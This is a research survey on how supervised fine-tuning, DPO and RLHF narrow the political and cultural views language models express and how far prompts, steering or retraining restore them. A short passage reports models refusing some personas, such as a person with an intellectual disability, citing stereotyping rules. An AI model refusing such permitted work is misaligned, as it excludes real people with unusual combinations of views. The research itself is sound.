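Much later work agrees that fine-tuning adds and removes little. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a dominant view that supervised fine-tuning brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining and mainly changes its style. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, add that a suppressed ability survives only for a limited time.

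Researchers trained small networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expressions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of these expressions. The networks quickly stopped producing the omitted ones. But when an omitted expression appeared in their input, they still treated it as equivalent to its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

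Suppression and the later loss of understanding have different causes. Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so it takes ten times as many steps when the learning rate is ten times lower. The loss of understanding comes from random differences between batches of training text, which make the weights wander. The distance they wander grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the same cut in learning rate makes the loss take a hundred times as many steps. This would help to explain why Jain and colleagues found old abilities better preserved after fine-tuning at low learning rates. Luo and colleagues could also delay or prevent the loss by pulling the weights back towards their original values, without changing the initial suppression.

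The same pattern appeared in a network trained on English and French and then on English alone. Its French writing broke down before step 100, but its internal representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that. The network recovered its French at once if Luo and colleagues reintroduced French text before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily if they waited longer.

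Whether a model has only stopped voicing a view or is losing it may therefore depend on how long it was fine-tuned. But Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and when they tried larger models that write computer code, the separation appeared in only some cases. Results for a grammar rule also may not apply to opinions, which are very different.

### Republicans and Democrats inside one model

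The political scientist Wendy K. Tam has studied opinions directly in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta published both the base model and the assistant made from it, so anyone can compare the two. Meta trained the assistant through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which generates many answers and keeps the best for training) and DPO.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) first looked for where the assistant represents partisanship. Tam recorded the assistant's internal activity on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress and trained a classifier at every layer to predict the author's party from that activity. At layer 18, the classifier scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. Its weights define a partisan direction. As with a truth probe, a text's position along this direction gives its partisan score, positive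 for Republican-sounding text and negative for Democratic-sounding text.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences. They covered political disputes, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking. These pairs are typical:

| Unfinished sentence | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The Heritage Foundation promotes... | Lists principles in the foundation's own voice | Introduces a conservative think tank and numbers its positions |
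| The ACLU fights for... | Continues as the ACLU, using "we" | Describes the organisation and lists its issues |
| Abortion access in America should be... | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic complex and summarises the arguments |
| Medicare for All would... | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposal neutrally |
| The best way to cook a steak is... | Practical advice | Practical advice |

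The base model's text favours the left in one sentence and the right in another, as we would expect if the model infers who is writing. The assistant writes as the same careful summariser throughout.

The internal scores also narrowed. In the base model they ran from −0.5 for the ACLU sentence to 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation sentence, a range of 1.753. In the assistant they ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. A range depends only on the two most extreme scores, but the standard deviation of all 84 scores also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07. The Heritage sentence alone accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance.

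Almost all the assistant's scores were slightly positive, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet, and much of the rest to a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets. A partisan score can evidently reflect style as well as opinion. Other researchers have found that chatbots lean left, and Tam suggests this is because their tests usually make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer.

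### Silent features and steering

To investigate what produced the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the language model's internal activity down into a small set of features, here up to 64 at a time from a dictionary of 32,768. Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top-ranked features and identified five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on President Biden, progressive advocacy, and crime and inflation.

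In the assistant, these five features were at exactly zero on all 84 sentences. This is less striking given that they were only occasionally active in the base model. The assistant also used far fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706 in the base model, and on a typical sentence only 28% of the active features were the same in both versions. One of the five features, which Tam labelled social justice advocacy, also responded to sentences about a healthy breakfast and buying a car, so the labels are only approximate.

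Tam then tested whether these features could influence what the models wrote. He used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it writes. He tested two of the political features, three features of style and the full partisan direction, each at several strengths on 12 sentences. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when steered with the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative when steered with the progressive one. The assistant described the programmes' aims in balanced terms both times.

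Tam concludes that post-training stops partisan features from affecting the text but leaves the features in place. As partial evidence, Tam reports that steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both versions of the model. But adding a fixed direction changes the score by a fixed amount in any model, so the match is not evidence of how either version represents politics. The difference between the texts the two versions produced is better evidence for Tam's conclusion.

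Even so, Tam's own earlier experiment shows that "cut" is too strong. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the assistant along the full partisan direction on 150 contested prompts, and its stance often changed. Steered left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. Steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and invented a quotation from a real Republican congressman. Its answers about cars and home energy did not change. Removing the direction worked less well, and the Medicare answer still sounded conservative, so partisanship probably isn't confined to one direction. The assistant resisted steering along single features but not along the full direction. Its partisan voices seem harder to trigger than the base model's, but still usable.

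Other comparisons of assistants with their base models fit this milder reading. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, in the same two versions of Llama. Some of these heads help the model adopt a wrong answer stated in the prompt. The ten strongest in the later layers had almost the same effect in both versions, while the ten strongest in the assistant's earlier layers had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Post-training had preserved or strengthened the mechanism by which a stated opinion affects the answer.

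Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, scaled the contribution of fine-tuning up and down. At each layer, they calculated what the base model's layer would have produced from the same input, attributed the rest of the output to fine-tuning, and multiplied that part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. At 1.25, Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. Models' stated opinions on many other political and religious questions also shifted with the factor. Fine-tuning had evidently promoted some views and suppressed others, in both cases by degrees.

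### How far Tam's result reaches

Tam studied one 8-billion-parameter model and one developer's post-training. The partisan direction came from the assistant, so the base model's scores can't strictly be read as left or right. Tam would have needed to train another classifier on the base model's own activity to read them that way. The narrower range shows that the assistant varies less than the base model along the assistant's partisan direction, but the base model may have a somewhat different one.

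The prompt format could also explain some of the difference. Tam doesn't report whether the assistant received the sentences inside its usual chat markers. If it did, and the scores came from a closing marker that is the same for every prompt, the scores would tend to bunch together for that reason alone.

The partisan views Tam studied can also survive fine-tuning more easily than discredited ones. Each American party has tens of millions of supporters, and the base model was trained on a great deal of text by both sides. The belief that the Earth is flat has far fewer defenders, and raters have a much better reason to mark it down. Under the reweighting formula, such a view starts with a smaller share and loses more of it. If raters also penalise the view when someone asks for it, a prompt may not be enough to bring it back.

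## When training makes a view hard to reach on request

A chatbot that suggests a beef stew to someone who has said nothing about their diet has made a reasonable guess. If it still suggests beef after the user mentions being vegan, the problem is more serious. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, by Jessica Dierking, Itai Shapira and Niclas Boehmer, distinguishes default collapse, where a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where instructions to take another perspective work less well or stop working.

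### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues wanted questions with two reasonable answers, so that they could attribute a model's failure to follow either side to its training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers checked. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, such as fixing a trip's itinerary in advance or leaving it open. The actions express opposite ends of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism against collectivism, avoidance of uncertainty, competition against care, long-term against short-term thinking, and indulgence against restraint.

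For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, which makes twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out every question about work or family, and a third of the questions on each of the other topics, to test the models on.

To measure steerability, they described one side of a question as a principle and ordered the model to follow it, even against its own preference. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching answer for both sides. A model that guesses would score about 25%, and one that gives the same answer both times would score zero.

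Supervised fine-tuning narrowed Llama's default almost at once. Its steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, and to 0.9% by the end of training. The results for work and family, which were not in the training data, were about the same as for topics that were, so the model had learned to favour one side of the value in general.

Dierking and colleagues trained some RLHF reward models on preferences from raters who disagreed. When three quarters of the preferences favoured one side, the reward model still scored that side's answer higher on most questions. At the strongest setting, the language model trained with it took the majority's side by default 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the raters were unanimous, so the dissenting quarter had no visible effect. With a 55 to 45 split, the model took the majority's side 70% of the time, which is still more than the majority's 55%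 share.

### One problem without the other

Light DPO training narrowed the views a model gave by default but left it mostly steerable. After light training (β = 0.5), GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side by default on nearly every question but could still be steered on more than 80% of them. With β at 20, it could be steered on fewer than 25%.

The reverse case comes from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, from which Dierking and colleagues selected questions on which most atheists disagree with most Protestants. Before any one-sided training, the model's answers split 52 to 48 between the two groups' positions, yet it was steerable on only 42% of the questions. The test had just 50 questions, so the figure is rough, but a balanced default clearly did not make the model good at answering for either group.

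### Choosing an answer and writing one

Llama lost less than the 0.9% figure suggests, because it could still argue for a position that it could no longer select from a list. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models to answer in their own words and had another model rate the position on a seven-point scale, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When told to take the side opposed by its training, the fine-tuned Llama averaged 5.12, down from 6.28 before the training. At a slightly earlier checkpoint it averaged 4.89, although it picked the trained answer almost every time in multiple choice.

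The training used only multiple-choice questions, which probably explains why that format was affected more. But free writing also changed. Llama's unprompted answers moved toward the trained side, from 4 to 6.09, and GPT-4.1 mini's written arguments for the opposing side weakened at the last two checkpoints.

A small β should keep a model close to its starting point, but after RLHF, free-form steerability fell to 4.31 at β = 10, compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000, even though the default at β = 10 had barely moved toward the trained side. Longer training lowered free-form steerability at every setting. However, the judge rejected 31% of the free-form answers at β = 10 as malformed, so this training may have damaged the model's writing more generally.

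### Can't or won't

A model that ignores an instruction may not know which answer the requested side would give, or it may know and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they tested recognition, the ability to tell which answer expresses a named perspective. The prompt again described one side and listed the two answers, but it asked only which answer fitted the description and told the model that its own preference didn't matter.

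The model's ability to recognise the right answer fell along with its steerability. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answer, which suggests it was unable to give it. On a smaller number, it recognised the right answer but did not give it when told to.

They then took the fine-tuned Llama models and trained them further on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. Both measures soon rose above 90% on held-out questions. These are the averages over the twelve runs:

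| Llama 3.1 | Takes trained side by default | Recognition | Steerability | Free-form steerability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% | 6.28 |
| After one-sided fine-tuning | 100% | 11% | 0.9% | 5.85 |
| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% | 6.63 |

The starting figure is 50% only because it averages runs trained in opposite directions. The last column averages results for instructions toward both sides. The default persisted after recognition training in most runs, but in one run the model went back to taking the trained side only 35% of the time.

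Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one task may have carried over to the other without recognition being the reason. They also ran each training setup only once. After recognition training, seven of the twelve models put less than a fifth of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes those models' scores less reliable. The other five put at least half of their probability on the letters and had an average steerability of 95%, so low probability on the letters probably doesn't explain the recovery.

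The limits of the recognition test are another reason to doubt that lost recognition causes lost steerability. Before training, Llama followed instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. On the religious survey questions, the gap was wider, at 42% and 14%. If a model had to pass this test to follow an instruction, it couldn't follow instructions on more questions than it passed, so the test must miss some of what the model knows. The fine-tuned Llama also wrote arguments for a side that it could seldom pick out, which would be hard without some grasp of what that side thinks. "Can't" here seems to mean that the model can't match a description to one of two listed answers, which is a narrower failure than not understanding the view.

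Refusals can also be misleading, because a model that refuses a harmless request may have nothing to say rather than be unwilling to say it. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) compared two models on political instructions. The model that was easier to steer, both left and right, used 7.3 times as many distinct political features in its internal activity as the other, which refused more often. When Kabir disabled a small set of political features in the steerable model, it also refused more often.

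### What the recovery says about latent views

After one-sided fine-tuning, a strongly worded prompt no longer produced the opposing answers in multiple choice. They were still latent, and a short course of training brought them out, even though that training never required the model to take a side.

However, brief training can teach a model something new as well as uncover what it already had. Recognition training showed Llama hundreds of worked examples of which answer belongs to which side. It raised steerability on the survey questions to 66% for politics and 78% for religion. Before any one-sided training, those figures were 46% and 42%, so at least part of the gain went beyond recovering what Llama could already do.

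In their plot-twist experiment, Jain and colleagues could tell the two apart by also training a network that had never learned to write twists. That comparison is hard to repeat with collectivism, because every large language model has been trained on text about it. Llama recovered quickly, so it had probably kept most of what it needed, but we can't say how much without such a comparison.

### Models that developers have released

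Training a model on one side of one value is far cruder than what developers do. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied released models in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained to follow requests. They steered the models with examples. A prompt might give one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model had to predict that person's next answer.

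Their collection of tests, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, film ratings and draws from random distributions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, significantly raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts leave one comparison out). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to the goal of instruction tuning.

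Instruction tuning made the models worse at using examples when the examples had to override what the models would otherwise predict, but not in general. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the same kind of prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Accuracy also understates the change. On the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the base model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of around 22%, and the tuned model gave it less than 2%. (These probabilities are calculated from the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability.) The tuned model was far more confident, including when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong expectations that a few examples can't shift. In terms of Andreas's encyclopedia, the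 base model starts with many possible authors and uses the examples to narrow them down, while the tuned model's choice of author is nearly fixed before it reads the examples.

### Answering as people do

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether post-training makes models worse at representing people's opinions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, trace much of the conflict to a difference between two tasks. In emulation, a model answers a survey many times as an individual member of a group, and researchers add up the answers. In estimation, it estimates the share of the group that would choose each answer.

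They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one. In emulation, the base models' errors were between 0.25 and 0.27 and the post-trained models' between 0.37 and 0.46. In estimation, the post-trained model did better in two of the three pairs. So a model may estimate accurately how opinion divides and still fail to reproduce the division when it answers as the people concerned. The base models were still not good emulators by this measure, since giving every answer an equal share produces an error of 0.27. They did clearly better than equal shares on a second measure, which gives credit for near misses.

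Base models also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican, and so produces a stereotype. They accept a simpler possible explanation, that post-training just makes the output less varied.

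*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human responses, with a score of 100 for a perfect match and 0 for treating all answers as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Instruction tuning improved predictions for questions on which most people agree and worsened them for questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, which helps models interpret the task but also makes them spread their probability over too few answers. Models did worst at simulating religious and ideological groups, which are the groups a user looking for a minority view would most need them to simulate.

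Behaviour shows a similar pattern to opinion. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) had models predict nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because accuracy also fell. Many of these experiments have little to do with viewpoints (one asks people whether "bunkpunk" is an English word), so they are only indirect evidence about steerability.

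Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from such experiments. It predicted people's responses better, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks it had not been trained on. Further training can therefore improve a model's predictions of people if the training data requires it to make them.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues designed their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, around that possibility. It trains a base model on tasks like those in Spectrum Suite. Each training text describes a task and then lists examples in random order, such as one person's answers to a survey. The model learns to predict only the answers, using the description and questions as context.

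For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how common that answer is. For later answers, it does best by inferring from the earlier ones what this person is like. A fifth of the texts leave out the description, so the model has to rely on the earlier answers alone.

The tuned models gave the right answers more probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less, improving in three comparisons, falling in two and tying in ten. The method also increased variety. When Sorensen and colleagues described a task with many valid answers and sampled 100 attempts, their tuned models gave an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 from instruction-tuned models and 5.8 from base models.

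These models are poor assistants, though. On a test of following precise instructions, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41%, compared with 81% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. They also try to match whatever description they receive, however harmful. The experiments covered only models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

To test whether instruction tuning destroys steerability, Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned. On multiple-choice tasks, one pass through 38,800 training texts reduced these models' loss from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models, slightly better than the base models' 1.19. Some of this improvement may be new learning, as with recognition training, but instruction tuning had evidently not done lasting damage.

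### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy for the default instead. In stance-distribution matching, a developer decides how often each perspective should appear in answers to questions on which people reasonably differ. Training then adds a penalty for departing from that target:

objective = average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, base model) − (1/η) × KL(mix of stances, target)

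The smaller η (eta) is, the more the target counts. They prove that the best possible model under this objective changes only how often each stance appears. Among answers that take the same stance, it keeps the proportions that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The share of each stance becomes a compromise:

share(stance) ∝ (share under RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

For the developer of 1930, ordinary training at β = 5 cut the heterodox share from 20% to 0.17%. If the developer instead sets a target of 30% and η = 1, α is 5/6 and the share is about 14.6%. Raising β further lowers the share only slightly, and never below 13.6%, whereas under ordinary training it would approach zero.

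The practical version is less exact. One model classifies prompts by whether they raise the chosen value, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale. An answer gets extra reward if its stance is rarer than the target and loses reward if its stance is too common. The method matches the target across many questions, so a model could give a one-sided answer to each one as long as the overall mix matched the target.

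In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded competitiveness while setting a target for views on hierarchy. The default probability of the competitive answer rose from 43% to 97%. The model's views on hierarchy also moved closer to the target, with the KL divergence between them falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In a second run, which rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism, the divergence fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both values.

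Neither the proof nor the test shows that a model trained this way stays steerable. The method helps a view appear without being requested. If a view should appear only on request, recognition training addresses the problem more directly and leaves most of the model's default behavior unchanged.

### Three grades of availability

These experiments suggest grading a view by how much work it takes to get a model to express it.

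A view is available by prompt if the model expresses it well when someone asks in ordinary words. For the lightly trained GPT-4.1 mini, both sides of each value remained available by prompt. Availability also depends on the test format. The heavily trained Llama failed when it had to choose an answer but partly succeeded when it could write one. Tests of free writing are therefore more relevant to a historian who wants an essay.

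Other views come back only after brief retraining, as Llama's multiple-choice answers did. This grade matters mainly to developers and to anyone who can download a model's weights. The best way to judge whether retraining is brief is to compare it with how long the same training takes in a model that never had the ability. If fine-tuning continues, a view may not stay at this grade, given the slow loss that Luo and colleagues observed.

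A view is absent from a model if prompts fail to bring it out and retraining teaches it no faster than learning from nothing. None of these experiments shows this for a value or an opinion. The model that refused Kabir's political instructions comes closest, because it had few political features, but a count of features doesn't measure how quickly the model would learn. Absence is most plausible for views that hardly anyone has written down. The flat Earth has books, videos and forums in its favour, so a large model that defends it badly probably has the material. Trying a better prompt also takes much less work than retraining.

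## How prompts bring out minority views, and where they fail

People can ask for an unusual view in several ordinary ways, and each leaves the model a different amount to work out. One such view is that English spelling should follow pronunciation. Few people campaign for it, and it harms nobody. Evidence alone can't settle the question because it depends partly on values, as does the dispute between collectivism and individualism.

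### Five ways of asking

| Way of asking | Example prompt | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Name the position | "Argue that English spelling should follow pronunciation." | The conclusion, but no reasons |
| Describe a person | "Answer as a retired primary school teacher. Should English spelling change?" | Evidence about the speaker, but not the speaker's view |
| Give past answers | "This person wants the US to go metric and schools to drop cursive. What would they say about spelling?" | Evidence about what the person believes, without a label |
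| Ask for the strongest case | "Make the best case for phonetic spelling to a sceptical linguist." | The conclusion and a standard for the argument |
| Ask for several views | "What views do people hold about reforming English spelling, and why?" | A request for a range, but not the views in it |

The weighted sum over possible authors helps explain the differences. When a prompt names the position, almost any author who would continue the text argues for reform, so the model hardly needs to infer who is writing. A description or a set of past answers only makes some authors more likely than others, and the model may infer the wrong one. For example, describing the author as a retired teacher may not produce an argument for reform, because many retired teachers like the spelling they taught.

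Asking for the strongest case for a minority view should help. Writing in favour of spelling reform, for example, ranges from careful linguistics to angry letters, and a prompt that simply asks for an argument could produce either. If a prompt asks for several views without naming them, the response can easily omit a minority position.

### When the view doesn't fit the person

Naming a position works less well when the prompt also describes someone who would seldom hold it. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, measured this on GPT-3.5 and six models built on Llama 2. They paired stances on politics, race and gender from Pew surveys with groups such as liberals or women. They call a persona incongruous if members of the group are less likely to hold the stance, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. Such people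 are common, and by their count 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Each model wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stance in the prompt or the opposite one. The steerability score is the percentage that supported the requested stance. These are the averages over the seven models:

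| Topic | Stance alone | Stance with a group that favours it | Stance with a group that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Liu and colleagues' main result is that models were 9.7% less steerable toward incongruous personas. This figure is the average gap between the last two columns, in percentage points. When the models failed, they sometimes wrote the stereotypical view of the persona's group, even though the prompt had stated the opposite. Compared with giving the stance alone, adding a fitting description raised steerability by almost nothing, while adding an unfitting one lowered it by nearly 16 points in politics. Someone who only wants the argument for phonetic spelling may therefore get a better result by leaving out a persona unlikely to support it, such as a Latin teacher.

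Those models are now obsolete, but later work finds related problems. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, gave backstories based on survey respondents to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had them predict the respondents' answers. With a prompt alone, average accuracy was between 27% and 29%. On politics, all three models scored 13.8%, which suggests that they gave much the same answers whoever the prompt described.

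This task is harder than the 2024 task because the prompt may not state the view. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a climate activist opposes phasing out coal because of worries about the power grid, and the backstory gives no hint of this. A model that guesses wrong may lack the information it needs. Training small added components on simulated conversations raised average accuracy to between 38% and 41%. All three models are small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

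More recent models still invent details about people. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-v4-pro, on inferring users' profiles. The rate of unsupported inferences was 44.8% for people who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for people who defied them, and it was higher for the first group in every model. Details that contradict a stereotype therefore seem to reduce unsupported inferences a little. But most of the errors in both groups were fabrications unrelated to stereotypes, and the rate of those differed less, at 32.1% and 29.4%.

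Some models refuse to take on certain personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes one that sometimes refused to write as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping. It also reports refusals of personas that a model treated as contradictory. Refusing these personas could exclude some real people, since many hold unexpected combinations of views.

### How far a prompt can move a model

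Liu and colleagues scored what a model wrote after an instruction, without subtracting what it would have written anyway. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed steerability indices that start from the default. Their system prompt told a model that it abided by certain principles and then listed statements typical of a trait, such as the importance of being organised. They then asked the model whether it would say various other statements that expressed the trait or its opposite. For steering toward a trait, the index is:

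index = (distance from default to full agreement − distance from steered answers to full agreement) / (distance from full agreement to full rejection)

The full index measures distances between distributions of scores, but for simplicity, suppose we track only the share of answers that express the trait. A model that gives utilitarian answers 60% of the time by default, and 80% when steered toward utilitarianism, has an index of (0.4 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.2 in that direction. If steering it away from utilitarianism lowers the share to 20%, its index in that direction is (0.6 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.4.

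More statements generally produced more steering, and the more advanced models needed fewer of them. Many models leaned one way before any steering and moved more easily in one direction than in the other. For example, several were easier to steer away from utilitarianism than toward it. The formula can cause part of this asymmetry, because a model that already agrees 90% of the time can gain at most 0.1. A low index may therefore mean that the model expresses the requested view by default. Miehling and colleagues also relied on yes-or-no answers, which can differ from what a model writes in an essay.

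### Why preference training seemed both to help and to hurt

In Liu and colleagues' tests, preference training made models more steerable. Models with only supervised fine-tuning scored 81.1% on average, compared with 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually made models worse at adapting to a person. These results are compatible because the two studies compared different models on different tasks.

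Liu and colleagues included no base models in their comparison. Even their lowest-scoring group had already learned to follow instructions, and DPO improved that ability. The RLHF figure is less clear because it comes from Meta's chat models, which had different training data. Sorensen and colleagues compared finished assistants with base models, so their result reflects the combined effect of all post-training.

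The prompts also gave the models different information. Liu and colleagues stated the view, and the model only had to write something in its favour. Sorensen and colleagues usually gave only examples, which post-trained models tend to underuse. Post-training can therefore make a model better at carrying out a stated instruction but worse at inferring an unstated view.

How well a model does also depends on the scoring. A model that writes nearly the same speech for every liberal can score 100% if the test checks only whether the speech takes the expected side, but it will do badly if the test measures how much probability it gave to one liberal's actual answer. In Liu and colleagues' data, the RLHF models' statements were up to 58.2% less varied in meaning. On free-text tasks, Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning made predictions worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better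 in only 2.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a described person at a time, across 57 attributes, and measured how far a model's preference between two answers shifted. In the three models where they could follow each stage of training, DPO mostly scaled these shifts by a common factor, while supervised fine-tuning changed them unevenly. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Rewording the prompt also altered the pattern, so a description that works well may work less well in another phrasing.

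Preference training can still lower steerability when it is one-sided, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

### A large change is not always an accurate one

A persona prompt can move a model a long way in the wrong direction. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend comparing both the default answers and the steered ones with the answers real people give:

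improvement = distance(default, group) − distance(steered, group)

Suppose 30% of retired teachers favour phonetic spelling. A model answers in favour of it 10% of the time by default, and 70% of the time when told to answer as a retired teacher. The prompt had a large effect, but the model's distance from the real teachers grew from 0.2 to 0.4, so the improvement is −0.2. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which groups barely differ, since a model whose answers differ between groups on those questions is probably using a stereotype.

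Zhou and colleagues found this problem in survey data. The trained version of a model always responded more strongly to persona descriptions than the base version, but it sometimes matched people less well. Making its probabilities less extreme removed most of that disadvantage, but didn't correct cases where the model put the groups in the wrong order, such as when it made the more supportive group less supportive.

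### Working out a view from past answers

A person's earlier answers are often better evidence than a demographic label, because people with the same label disagree. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, built personas from such answers alone. Their data came from 18,339 people and 1,476 survey questions, with each person answering only some of them. They gave every person and every question a list of 16 numbers and adjusted the numbers until this formula matched the known answers:

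predicted answer = person · question

Answers run from 0 to 1, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. With two numbers instead of 16, a person at (0.9, 0.1) and a question at (0.8, 0.2) give an answer of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. People who answer alike get similar numbers, whatever their age or party.

Li and colleagues sorted the people into six clusters, each mixing several demographic groups. In one mainly Republican cluster, 72% said that easy legal access to guns contributes "not too much" to gun violence, compared with 15% of the whole sample. The label "Republican" alone would not identify these people, since other Republicans were in other clusters.

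Li and colleagues steered a language model by training a small second network to turn numbers representing a person's past answers into artificial tokens, which were placed before the question. This improved on their best baseline by 57% to 77%. The gain shows how much information past answers contain, but users can't type such tokens, so it doesn't show what a written prompt can achieve.

A written prompt can still include a person's past answers, and unlike fine-tuning, it leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. But the findings of Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary assistant may use those answers poorly. If the user can tell from the answers what the person thinks about spelling, it is probably better to state that view directly.

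### Asking for the whole range

The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its answer to a contested question includes all the reasonable views in that range. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues tested eight models for this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions.

Each participant wrote down their own view on three of the questions, then rated how well each model's answer represented it. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A view counts as covered if the people in its group give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one question is:

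coverage = number of views the answer represents / number of views people hold

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. About 66% of participants held those two views, so weighting the score by popularity would raise it to 0.66. The unweighted score therefore shows more clearly when minority views are missing.

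The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Taking the best answer from any of the eight models for each view would have raised coverage to 0.69, so some of what one model left out appeared in another's answer. In a comparison of seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem less politically neutral to other raters, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but one could arise because a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out unusual opinions. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats the range of views a model will express as separate from its default position.

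Coverage has an obvious loophole, because a model can raise it by listing everything it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with a second measure:

validity = number of listed views that people hold / number of views listed

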